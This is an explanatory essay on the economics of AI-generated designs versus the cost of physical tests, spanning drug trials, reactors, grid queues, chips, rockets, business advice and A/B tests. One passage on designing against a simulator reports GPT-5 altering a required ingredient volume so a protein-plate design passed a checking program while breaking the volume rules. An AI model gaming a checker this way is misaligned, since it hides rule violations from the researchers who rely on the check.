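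Even a simulation that is right 75 per cent of the time, both for drugs that work and for drugs that don't, would be valuable. With Norstella's Phase III pass rate of 55 per cent and $120 million per trial, a company spends about $218 million on Phase III trials for each success. If it drops every drug that fails the simulation, 79 per cent of its real trials succeed and the cost per success falls to $153 million, but it also discards a quarter of the drugs that would have worked.

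A good simulation would also raise demand for candidates. To choose 100 drugs for Phase III trials, the company would need about 190 candidates instead of 100. But the extra candidates must already have passed Phase II, so the company would have to pay for more early trials as well as more molecules.

### Designing against the simulator

A simulator that has done well on past drugs may do worse once designers use it to search for new ones. Suppose a program makes small changes to a molecule and keeps each change that raises the simulated score. A change may raise the score because it improves the molecule or because the simulator is wrong about that change, and the score does not show which. As in the best-of-N model, only part of the predicted gain is real. On average, that part is half if the errors are as spread out as the real effects, and a tenth if the errors are three times as spread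 out. The errors tend to grow as the search goes on, because developers check a simulator on familiar molecules and the program moves towards unfamiliar ones with higher scores.

A simple version of this problem occurred in the protein experiment. GPT-5's recipes had to pass a checking program, and in one design GPT-5 tried to change the required volume of a basic ingredient to make room for others. The program accepted the design, and the wells held more liquid than the rules allowed. The researchers corrected the program after seeing the plate. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors, but the researchers didn't find either error until they had run the plates.

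BioinvestGPT's correct forecasts were presumably about drugs that nobody had designed to do well in its simulation. If drug companies began adjusting their molecules until BioinvestGPT predicted success, its past accuracy would no longer be a reliable guide to its future accuracy. The best protection is to test some of the highest-scoring designs physically and use the results to correct the simulator. Cheap tests and good simulators therefore make each other more valuable, and a firm with both can safely use more designs than a firm with only a simulator.

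### Which tests are becoming cheap

Testing is becoming cheap when it uses small liquid samples or thin films, gives results within hours and allows a laboratory to run hundreds of tests side by side. Tests on powders are improving more slowly. Animal studies, long-term safety tests and trials that wait for fractures or deaths have become little cheaper, though simulations may reduce the number companies need. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative.

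Cheaper bench tests can restore spending on designs only if they account for a large enough share of the testing budget. In the earlier example with Hicks's formula, after the price of designs fell by 90 per cent, tests had to become about 75 per cent cheaper before spending on designs recovered. If automation makes bench tests 90 per cent cheaper and leaves the price of other tests unchanged, a drug company that spends 30 per cent of its testing budget at the bench saves only 27 per cent overall, which is far too little. A company that makes industrial enzymes and spends 90 per cent of its budget there saves 81 per cent, which is enough.

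## Engineering designs, prototypes and construction

Engineers can simulate many designs well enough to skip most physical tests. But testing is only part of the delay in building a large structure. Someone also has to approve the design, allow it on a particular site and pay to build it.

### From simulation to building site

The American company NuScale has taken a small nuclear reactor through most of these steps. The design grew out of research at Oregon State University that began around 2000. Engineers simulated how water would carry heat away from the core without pumps, then checked the results on a one-third-scale model with electric heaters in place of uranium. At the end of 2016 NuScale asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to certify the design. Certification settles most safety questions before anyone chooses a site. The company said the application cost more than $500 million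 to prepare. The commission certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale was offering a more powerful version that needed a separate approval.

Meanwhile, a Utah-based group of utilities was planning the first plant. Its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and too few utilities signed up for the electricity. The project ended in November 2023, before construction began.

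The table compares the cost of design with the cost of production in three industries. The cost of NuScale's application is a rough measure of design cost. The building's design cost is an assumed fee for architects and engineers of 10 per cent of the construction cost (5 to 15 per cent is common). The chip figures are Nvidia's spending in the year to January 2025 on research and development, which includes software, and on making its products.

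| | Design | Making or building | Design share | Fall in total cost if design becomes 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First NuScale plant | $0.5bn | $9.3bn | 5% | 5% |
| Office building | $5m | $50m | 9% | 8% |
| Nvidia's products | $12.9bn | $32.6bn | 28% | 26% |

Over ten identical NuScale plants, the design share would have dropped to about half a per cent. By Hicks's formula, shares this small keep demand for cheap designs inelastic unless extra design work can replace some of the construction, as it sometimes can. A design that cut the $9.3 billion cost by 20 per cent would have saved about $1.9 billion, nearly four times the cost of the application. Utilities therefore have far more reason to pay for a design that lowers construction costs than for one that was merely cheaper to produce.

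### Reactors on paper

Many reactor designs already exist. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) keeps a dashboard of small modular reactors (SMRs), which developers hope to build largely in factories. World Nuclear News' *There are now 127 different SMR designs, finds NEA report* reports that the 2025 edition lists 127 designs, up from 98 in the previous one, with 51 in licensing or in early talks with regulators. Seven, or about one in 18, were operating or under construction.

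A chart by the NEA (2024) classes 28 of the 127 concepts as not under active development, and leaving those out improves the ratio to one in 14. The NEA now tracks 129 designs but includes only 78 in the dashboard. About 25 of the other 51 are under development by companies that asked not to be included for now. The rest have stopped, lack money or staff, or are otherwise inactive.

The few small reactors in use are all in Russia and China (Zaremba, 2026, *Small Modular Reactors Finally Have Real Momentum in the U.S.*). The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, got a construction permit for one in September 2026 but had not set a date to break ground at the time. None of the new generation of land-based plants in the West has yet become a commercial reality (Gerrard, 2026, *Mapped*).

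Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's programme to put reactors in submarines, described this gap in a memo in June 1953. He wrote that an academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and light, needs little development, and is not being built by anyone. A practical reactor, in his description, is large, heavy, complicated and behind schedule, and takes an immense amount of work on apparently trivial problems such as corrosion. Rickover was not a neutral judge, because he had a practical reactor of his own to defend, and its land-based prototype had started up in Idaho about two months earlier. But the memo explains why a long list of designs reveals little about cost. Many of the expensive problems appear only when people start ordering parts and building. NuScale's cost estimate rose by three-quarters even before that stage.

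The economic case for small reactors also depends on building the same design many times, so that factories and crews get faster with practice. If that approach succeeds, utilities will buy many copies of a few designs, and most of the 127 designs will remain unbuilt even if reactor construction booms.

A recent American programme suggests that the rules for testing cause much of the delay. In August 2025 the Department of Energy picked 11 advanced reactor projects that it could authorise itself. By 4 July 2026, four reactors had achieved criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). One of the developers, Aalo Atomics, reached criticality less than eight months after breaking ground.

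Aalo's test ran at zero power, which produces almost no heat. The company says the test validated the physics of the core, the control systems and the fuelling procedure. It could not show how the cooling system and materials hold up over years of generating electricity, which is where the seemingly trivial problems Rickover described arise. Aalo plans a second reactor that will supply 10 megawatts to a data centre in 2027. If it meets that date, the argument that physical construction holds reactors back will look much weaker, at least for very small ones.

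### The queue for the grid

A power plant in the United States also needs a connection to the grid. The grid operator first studies whether the local lines can carry the plant's output and what upgrades the developer must pay for. If the developer accepts the cost, the two sign an agreement and the plant can go ahead. Plants that have applied but are not yet running make up the interconnection queue.

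*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual count of projects waiting to connect to the US grid, put the queue at 2,290 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024. The country's existing power plants had a total capacity of about 1,320 GW. The next edition, as summarised by the American Public Power Association, put the queue at 2,061 GW at the end of 2025. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 per cent was running by then and 75 per cent had been withdrawn.

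The typical wait from application to opening rose from 22 months for plants that opened in 2008 to 55 months for those that opened in 2024. Interconnection.fyi, a company that helps the laboratory collect its data, gives a median of 5.9 years for 2025, up from 5.1 years in its own figures for 2024.

The chance of completion depends heavily on the type of plant. These are Rand and colleagues' figures for applications made between 2000 and 2019.

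| Type | Share of applications built | Share of capacity built |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 58% | 21% |
| Gas | 30% | 17% |
| Wind | 20% | 15% |
| Solar | 13% | 9% |
| Battery | 8% | 5% |

Solar farms and batteries are probably the cheapest plants to design, because they consist of standard units on fairly flat land. They also have the lowest completion rates, which fits the idea that cheap designs lead developers to apply to build more plants than they complete. Part of the difference in completion rates may be due to timing, however, because 11 per cent of the solar applications were still active.

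### Why the queue overstates the supply of good projects

Applying to connect to the grid has been very cheap. Johnston, Liu and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue*, studied 4,174 applications from 2008 to 2020 to PJM, the largest American grid operator. A 20-megawatt project paid deposits of $12,000, $10,000 and $50,000 for three successive studies, and got back most of the money the studies didn't use. The deposits totalled about 0.2 per cent of the cost of building a wind or solar farm of that size.

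Developers also had no other good way to find out what a connection would cost. For one project in ten, the cost was at least $400,000 per megawatt, eight times the median, and similar projects could get very different bills. A developer who wants one solar farm can therefore apply at five sites, wait for the prices and build at the cheapest. The developer then withdraws the other four applications, which were for projects not worth building. The study screens projects much as tests screen drug candidates, and most of the projects in the queue are candidates waiting to be screened.

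Operators made this worse by studying applications in the order they arrived, which rewarded developers for claiming a place before they had a viable project. Pierce Atwood's *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023* explains that when a project withdrew late, the operator had to redo studies for the projects behind it, which raised their costs and caused more withdrawals. Clements, then a commissioner at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), also cited a warning from California's grid operator that its study results lose meaning when applications far exceed what the lines could carry.

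FERC changed the rules in 2023. Operators now study projects in batches and pay penalties for late results. Developers need rights to 90 per cent of their project's land when they apply, pay larger deposits and may face a penalty if they withdraw. More than 700 GW of projects left the queue in 2024 and more than 750 GW in 2025. The queue shrank by a fifth from its peak without a matching rise in construction, so its length was a poor measure of how many plants the country was failing to build.

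About 536 GW of the capacity in the queue has a draft or signed agreement, and more than 40 per cent of capacity has historically withdrawn even after signing. This suggests a useful stock of roughly 320 GW at most, plus any capacity that comes from projects without agreements. That is much less than 2,061 GW, but still about a quarter of the existing fleet.

### Faster studies or fewer applications

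If cheap applications slow the queue, charging more for them might speed it up. Johnston and colleagues find that applications do delay one another. A project with 10 per cent more projects ahead of it is 12.7 per cent less likely to receive its final study in a given quarter. PJM expected that study to take six months, but the median wait was 15 months.

But when they simulated an entry fee of $20,000 per megawatt, completed capacity fell by 0.3 per cent and the average wait grew slightly. The fee mostly kept out projects that would have left early anyway. Projects that stay for every study cause the most congestion, and they are also the most likely to be worth building. A deposit refunded on completion raised completed capacity by only 0.5 per cent.

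Delivering studies 50 per cent faster, by contrast, raised completed capacity by about 30 per cent, or 18.4 GW. This is among the clearest estimates in any field of how much a shortage of tests reduces output. However, it comes from a model whose results depend on its details. The 2024 version by Johnston and colleagues, for example, concluded that an entry fee could increase completed capacity. The data also end before FERC's reforms.

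The studies are engineering calculations, so AI may be able to relieve this shortage directly. In 2025, PJM began working with Tapestry, a Google project, to speed them up. Cheap computing could then increase the capacity to judge applications as well as the number of applications, whereas it cannot increase the capacity to run a fracture trial.

Even if studies were faster, developers would still need permits, buyers, equipment and finance afterwards. The median time from a signed agreement to operation rose from 11 months for plants finished in 2007 to 35 months for those finished in 2024. NYISO's *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026) reports that more than 100 clean energy projects have cleared the state's studies since 2019, and that 14 are in active construction.

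Strong demand for electricity can still get plants built. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that proposals for American gas plants doubled to 378 GW in the first half of 2026, half of it for data centres that would generate power on site. Capacity under construction rose 76 per cent to 52 GW over the same period. Jenny Martos, who wrote the underlying report, says it is almost impossible to tell which of the other proposals are realistic.

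### Cheaper drawings and the supply of buildings

The history of computer-aided design helps show whether cheaper drawings lead to more construction. From the 1980s, it replaced the drawing board, and architects could change a plan in minutes instead of redrawing it. Yet Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that value added per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Cheaper drawings did not make building cheap, although software may have prevented a larger fall in productivity, and newer buildings are more complex.

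Permits are one likely reason construction productivity has stagnated. In *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024), Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues argue that local land-use rules keep projects small, which keeps building firms small and gives them little reason to invest in better methods. They estimate that American housebuilders would be about 60 per cent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. The estimate relies on the unproven assumption that half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal.

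Land prices measure the value of a permit more directly. Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber found that developers in Los Angeles pay about 50 per cent more for land that comes with approved plans. A developer can commission drawings for any plot, so most of that premium must be for the approval and the time it saves.

In California, making permits easier to get led to more building, with no comparable fall in the price of drawings. State laws that took effect from 2017 stopped cities from blocking most small second homes on existing plots, and permits for these homes rose from roughly 1,300 in 2016 to more than 20,000 in 2022. This created work for designers, but Los Angeles also began to offer pre-approved plans so that many owners could use the same one. As with reactors, part of the saving comes from using fewer designs for the same number of buildings.

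### Rocket engines in three weeks

Some engineering tests are fast enough for easily generated designs to be useful almost at once. Noyron, software from the Dubai company LEAP 71, uses physical and engineering rules written by people to turn requirements such as thrust and fuel into a shape that a metal 3D printer can make. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* describes two engines that went from specification to ignition in under three weeks. Each produces about two tonnes of thrust from methane and liquid oxygen. One has an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle, and the other is an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike.

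Ignition is an early test of an engine. LEAP 71 told Davies, who writes for the trade magazine TCT, that its kerosene engines now work first time and that its methane engines were close to doing so, which implies that the latter still needed corrections. Larger engines also take longer. LEAP 71 planned to fire one with ten times the thrust in 2026. Aspire Space (2026), which wants that engine for its spacecraft, announced in March that a Chinese firm had printed it and that firing would follow later in the year.

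Testing can go quickly once an engine exists. The Exploration Company (2026), a European spacecraft maker, ran 26 firings in seven weeks, all to refine one engine, and adjusted its approach after each result. The firings lasted 375 seconds in total, or about 14 seconds each.

Fast testing can have only a limited effect on sales of engine designs, because a rocket company needs one or two good engines and then makes many copies. It may go through far more versions before settling on a design, and it will pay for software that produces them, but the number of finished designs it wants depends on how many kinds of rocket it can sell. LEAP 71's tests are good evidence that the design stage can shrink to days, but they don't yet show that anyone spends more on engine design as a result.

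### Chips and the cost of one remaining error

Chip designers have gone furthest in replacing prototypes with simulation. They describe a circuit in code, simulate its behaviour on huge numbers of inputs, and use mathematical proofs to check some parts completely. They do this because a factory takes months to deliver the first chips, and the patterned masks for an advanced chip can cost tens of millions of dollars. Verification, the search for design errors before manufacture, often takes about half of a project's time.

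Verification catches nearly every error in a chip design, but one missed error can force the company to pay for new masks. In a 2024 survey by Siemens, which sells verification software, and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 per cent of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured. The success rate can be this low even when verification is very good. If a design starts with 1,000 serious errors and verification catches each with a probability of 99.8 per cent, the chance that none remains is about 14 per cent.

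AI already does some design work. Google has used AlphaChip, a system that arranges circuit blocks on a chip, for several generations of its own AI processors. Producing layouts faster is useful here because engineers can check them by computer within hours or days, whereas a new reactor layout can wait years for a regulator's approval.

Spending on chip design has grown faster than spending on chips. Sales of design software and ready-made circuit blocks rose from about $7.5 billion in 2014 to $19 billion in 2024, according to the industry's trade association, a factor of about 2.6. Worldwide chip sales rose by a factor of 1.9. The cost of designing each transistor fell because engineers reused more blocks and automated more of the work, so the figures are consistent with a demand elasticity above one. They do not prove it, because the AI boom raised demand for new chips regardless of design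 cost, and each generation was harder to design than the last. Part of the extra money also went on verification, which grew as cheaper circuits led chip companies to add more blocks that could interact with one another.

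## Business plans and research ideas put into practice

A shopkeeper who plans to cut prices has no simulator like the ones chip designers use, and usually has to test the plan on customers. A few experiments have tracked the results when people acted on AI-generated business advice and research ideas.

### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. About half, chosen at random, got free use of a WhatsApp adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others got a business guide, which only one owner mentioned afterwards. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80 per cent of the owners had never used generative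 AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

The adviser answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and the average owner received just under 24 in all. According to an earlier draft by Otis and colleagues, the adviser cost a few dollars per owner, compared with hundreds for most business training programmes.

The researchers surveyed the owners four times over two months and combined their revenue and profits into one measure. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on this measure. The main estimates were close to zero, with margins of error that include both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

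The average combined different results for stronger and weaker businesses. Among owners whose businesses had been performing above the median, those with the adviser did about 15 per cent better than those without it. Among owners of weaker businesses, those with the adviser did about 8 per cent worse, or nearly 10 per cent worse in the paper's final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain, which could be due to chance.

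Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, and a model trained on their messages could not tell the two groups apart. They differed in the advice they acted on. When weaker owners described recent changes, about 51 per cent of those with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 39 per cent of those without it. Lower prices reduce revenue unless they bring in enough extra customers. The stronger owners picked more specific suggestions, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent. This analysis was exploratory, and two months may be too short for some advertising to show results.

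In earlier experiments on tasks such as writing business documents, AI had helped the weakest workers most, but their task was narrow and they could use much of its output directly. A shop owner with two dozen suggestions can carry out only a few, just as a drug company can test only some of the molecules on a long list. The weaker owners might have benefited from a better way of choosing among suggestions, but probably not from getting more of them.

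### Research ideas that experts carried out

Experts also find it hard to judge ideas from written descriptions alone. In an earlier study, specialists in language processing rated research ideas from an AI system above ideas from human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher received a random idea within a preferred topic and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from the AI system or a human.

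The table gives average scores out of ten.

| | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended slightly behind. With only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is very unlikely to be.

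Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often assumed that the proposed method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons with established methods and how much computing the methods needed. The AI had been worse at planning projects that were practical to carry out. Six of its ideas called for human judges, whom the researchers replaced with software to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects does not change the main finding.

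On most measures, an idea's score before it was carried out correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. In the best-of-N model, this makes expert opinion a screen with low predictive validity. The errors also depended on whether an AI or a person had produced the idea, so a funder who relied on the first scores would have favoured the AI ideas and probably gained nothing by it. For the AI ideas, the correlation for "excitement" was negative, but 24 ideas are too few to show that picking the one rated most exciting is worse than picking at random.

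The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and all concerned ways of prompting language models. Newer models may produce better ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) examines whether AI ideas as a group resemble those in published papers, but not whether they work. It also cites research showing that AI reviewers focus less on novelty than experts do, so using AI to screen ideas may introduce new errors.

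These computing projects needed no laboratory, patients or customers, but each still cost about $2,700 in pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $114,000 for all 43. Si and colleagues considered the coding agents of the time too unreliable to do the work. Agents have improved greatly since then, and if they can do such projects cheaply, researchers will have less need to guess which ideas are good.

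### How often ideas work online

Online companies already test ideas in large numbers. In an A/B test, a company shows each user either the existing version of a page or a new one, chosen at random, and compares what the two groups do. Microsoft runs 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

Most ideas tested in A/B experiments fail to improve the measure they were meant to improve, according to estimates collected in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022).

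| Company or product | Share of ideas that succeed |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

Companies define success differently, so the ranking means little. Dmitriev (2016) adds that another third of the ideas at Microsoft made things measurably worse. Kohavi (2012) cites figures showing that Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009 and that about 10 per cent of them led to changes.

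Some of the apparent successes are also false. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, 100 of which really work, and its tests detect 80 of those 100. With the usual statistical threshold, about 22 of the 900 useless ideas will also look like improvements by chance, so more than a fifth of the company's apparent successes will do nothing. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyses 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimates that about 70 per cent of the effects were truly zero and that 18 to 25 per cent of the results that passed the usual threshold were false.

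Product teams had already judged these ideas worth testing, but teams can also undervalue good ideas. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a different way to display ad headlines on Bing. The change needed only a few days of programming, but managers gave it a low priority and it waited more than six months. According to an account quoted in GoodUI's *6 Tests By Ronny Kohavi*, an engineer finally tested it, and within hours revenue was so high that it triggered an alert for suspiciously good results. The change raised Bing's revenue by about 12 per cent.

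### Many small tests or a few large ones

The number of users limits how much a website can test. Bing's tests used about 19 million users and lasted 11 days on average, because engineers were looking for tiny effects. On a product of that size, an improvement of 0.1 per cent can be worth tens of millions of dollars. Each user can take part in several tests at once, but the company still has to choose between testing more ideas and testing each idea on more users.

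Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) show in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that whether a company should run a few large tests or many small ones depends on how unequal its ideas are in value. Suppose a company has 100 ideas and enough users for either ten large tests or 100 small ones. A large test measures an idea's value with a standard error of $0.5 million, while a small test, with a tenth of the users, has a standard error of $1.6 million. The company adopts an idea only if the test result makes the idea's expected value positive.

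| What the 100 ideas are worth | Expected gain, ten large tests | Expected gain, 100 small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gain $1m each, 90 lose $1m each | $0.9m | $0.5m |
| One gains $10m, 99 lose $1m each | $1.0m | $10.0m |

The good ideas are worth $10 million in total in both rows. In the first row, a small test is too imprecise to tell a good idea from a bad one, so the company does better by testing a few ideas properly. In the second, even a small test is very unlikely to miss the one great idea, but a company that tests only ten ideas has a 90 per cent chance of not testing that one.

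In the paper's model, the company should test every idea if the tail exponent is below three, however small the tests have to be. An earlier version, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), used 1,466 experiments to estimate that Bing's exponent was between one and two. By the earlier formula for fat tails, an exponent that low would give a price elasticity above two if the company could identify the best ideas. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the group's estimate that the top 2 per cent of ideas produced 74.8 per cent of Bing's past gains.

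The 2018 version estimates that if Bing ran smaller tests on more ideas, its gains would rise almost in proportion to the number of ideas. Bing could therefore use more ideas without more users, and it could test 20 per cent more just by not filtering them beforehand. This is strong evidence that limited test capacity does not always hold down demand for ideas. Bing can run smaller tests partly because user traffic is easy to divide, whereas a drug company cannot split one toxicity study among ten molecules.

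The result may not apply elsewhere, and the 2018 version warns against extending it to smaller or newer products. The model also assumes that tests are free. In practice, someone still has to program each idea, although AI is making programming cheaper too.

### When a test is too small

If a test is small enough, its most impressive results are nearly all luck. A 2023 marketing study with 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other page elements raised clicks by 55 per cent. *Power Analysis is Essential* calculates that detecting a 2 per cent improvement from the same baseline would take about 516,000 users for each version. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with two to three million users each, they measured increases of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none clearly different from zero.

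The same project tested other popular changes to web pages. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) report eight repeat tests with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were much smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Even these tests were too small to measure revenue or purchases reliably, so the researchers counted actions such as clicks and items added to a basket. Online companies therefore also rely on surrogate endpoints, even though a page can attract more clicks without selling more.

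These findings are compatible with the case for smaller tests at Bing, because a test a tenth the size of Bing's average would still have about 1.9 million users, some 2,000 times as many as the button study. A company that runs small tests has to discount surprising results and repeat them before acting, which uses up some of the traffic it saved.

### A website and a shop

The formula used earlier for bone-density trials, with its constant rounded up to 32, also gives the number of users or days of trading that a test needs. The table compares a website that has 100,000 visitors a day, 7.19 per cent of whom click, with a single shop that alternates between two ways of trading. The shop's daily takings are assumed to vary by 40 per cent around their average.

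| Improvement to be detected | Website visitors needed | Time on the website | Time in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,700 | 24 minutes | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 41,000 | 10 hours | 17 months |
| 2% | 1.0 million | 10 days | 35 years |

In practice, websites usually run a test for at least a week, since people behave differently on different days. The shop has more serious problems because seasons, competitors and prices all change over 17 months, and an owner who starts advertising in the same week as a discount cannot separate the two effects.

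This may partly explain why the weaker Kenyan owners followed bad advice. The owner of the shop in the table would need more than two years to detect an 8 per cent fall in takings. The researchers could detect a loss of that size only because they compared hundreds of businesses. A chain of 100 similar shops could detect a 10 per cent improvement in about a week if it compared each shop with its own usual takings, so it can use far more ideas than a single owner can.

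A plan for a new kind of shop is harder to test, even for a chain. Someone has to rent premises, hire staff, buy stock and trade for perhaps a full season to get one result. If that costs $50,000, trying 20 plans costs $1 million, whereas each headline tested on a website takes a few days of programming. An owner with $50,000 can try only one plan, so another 20 from an AI are useful only if one of them is better than the owner's current choice and the owner can tell this without trying it.
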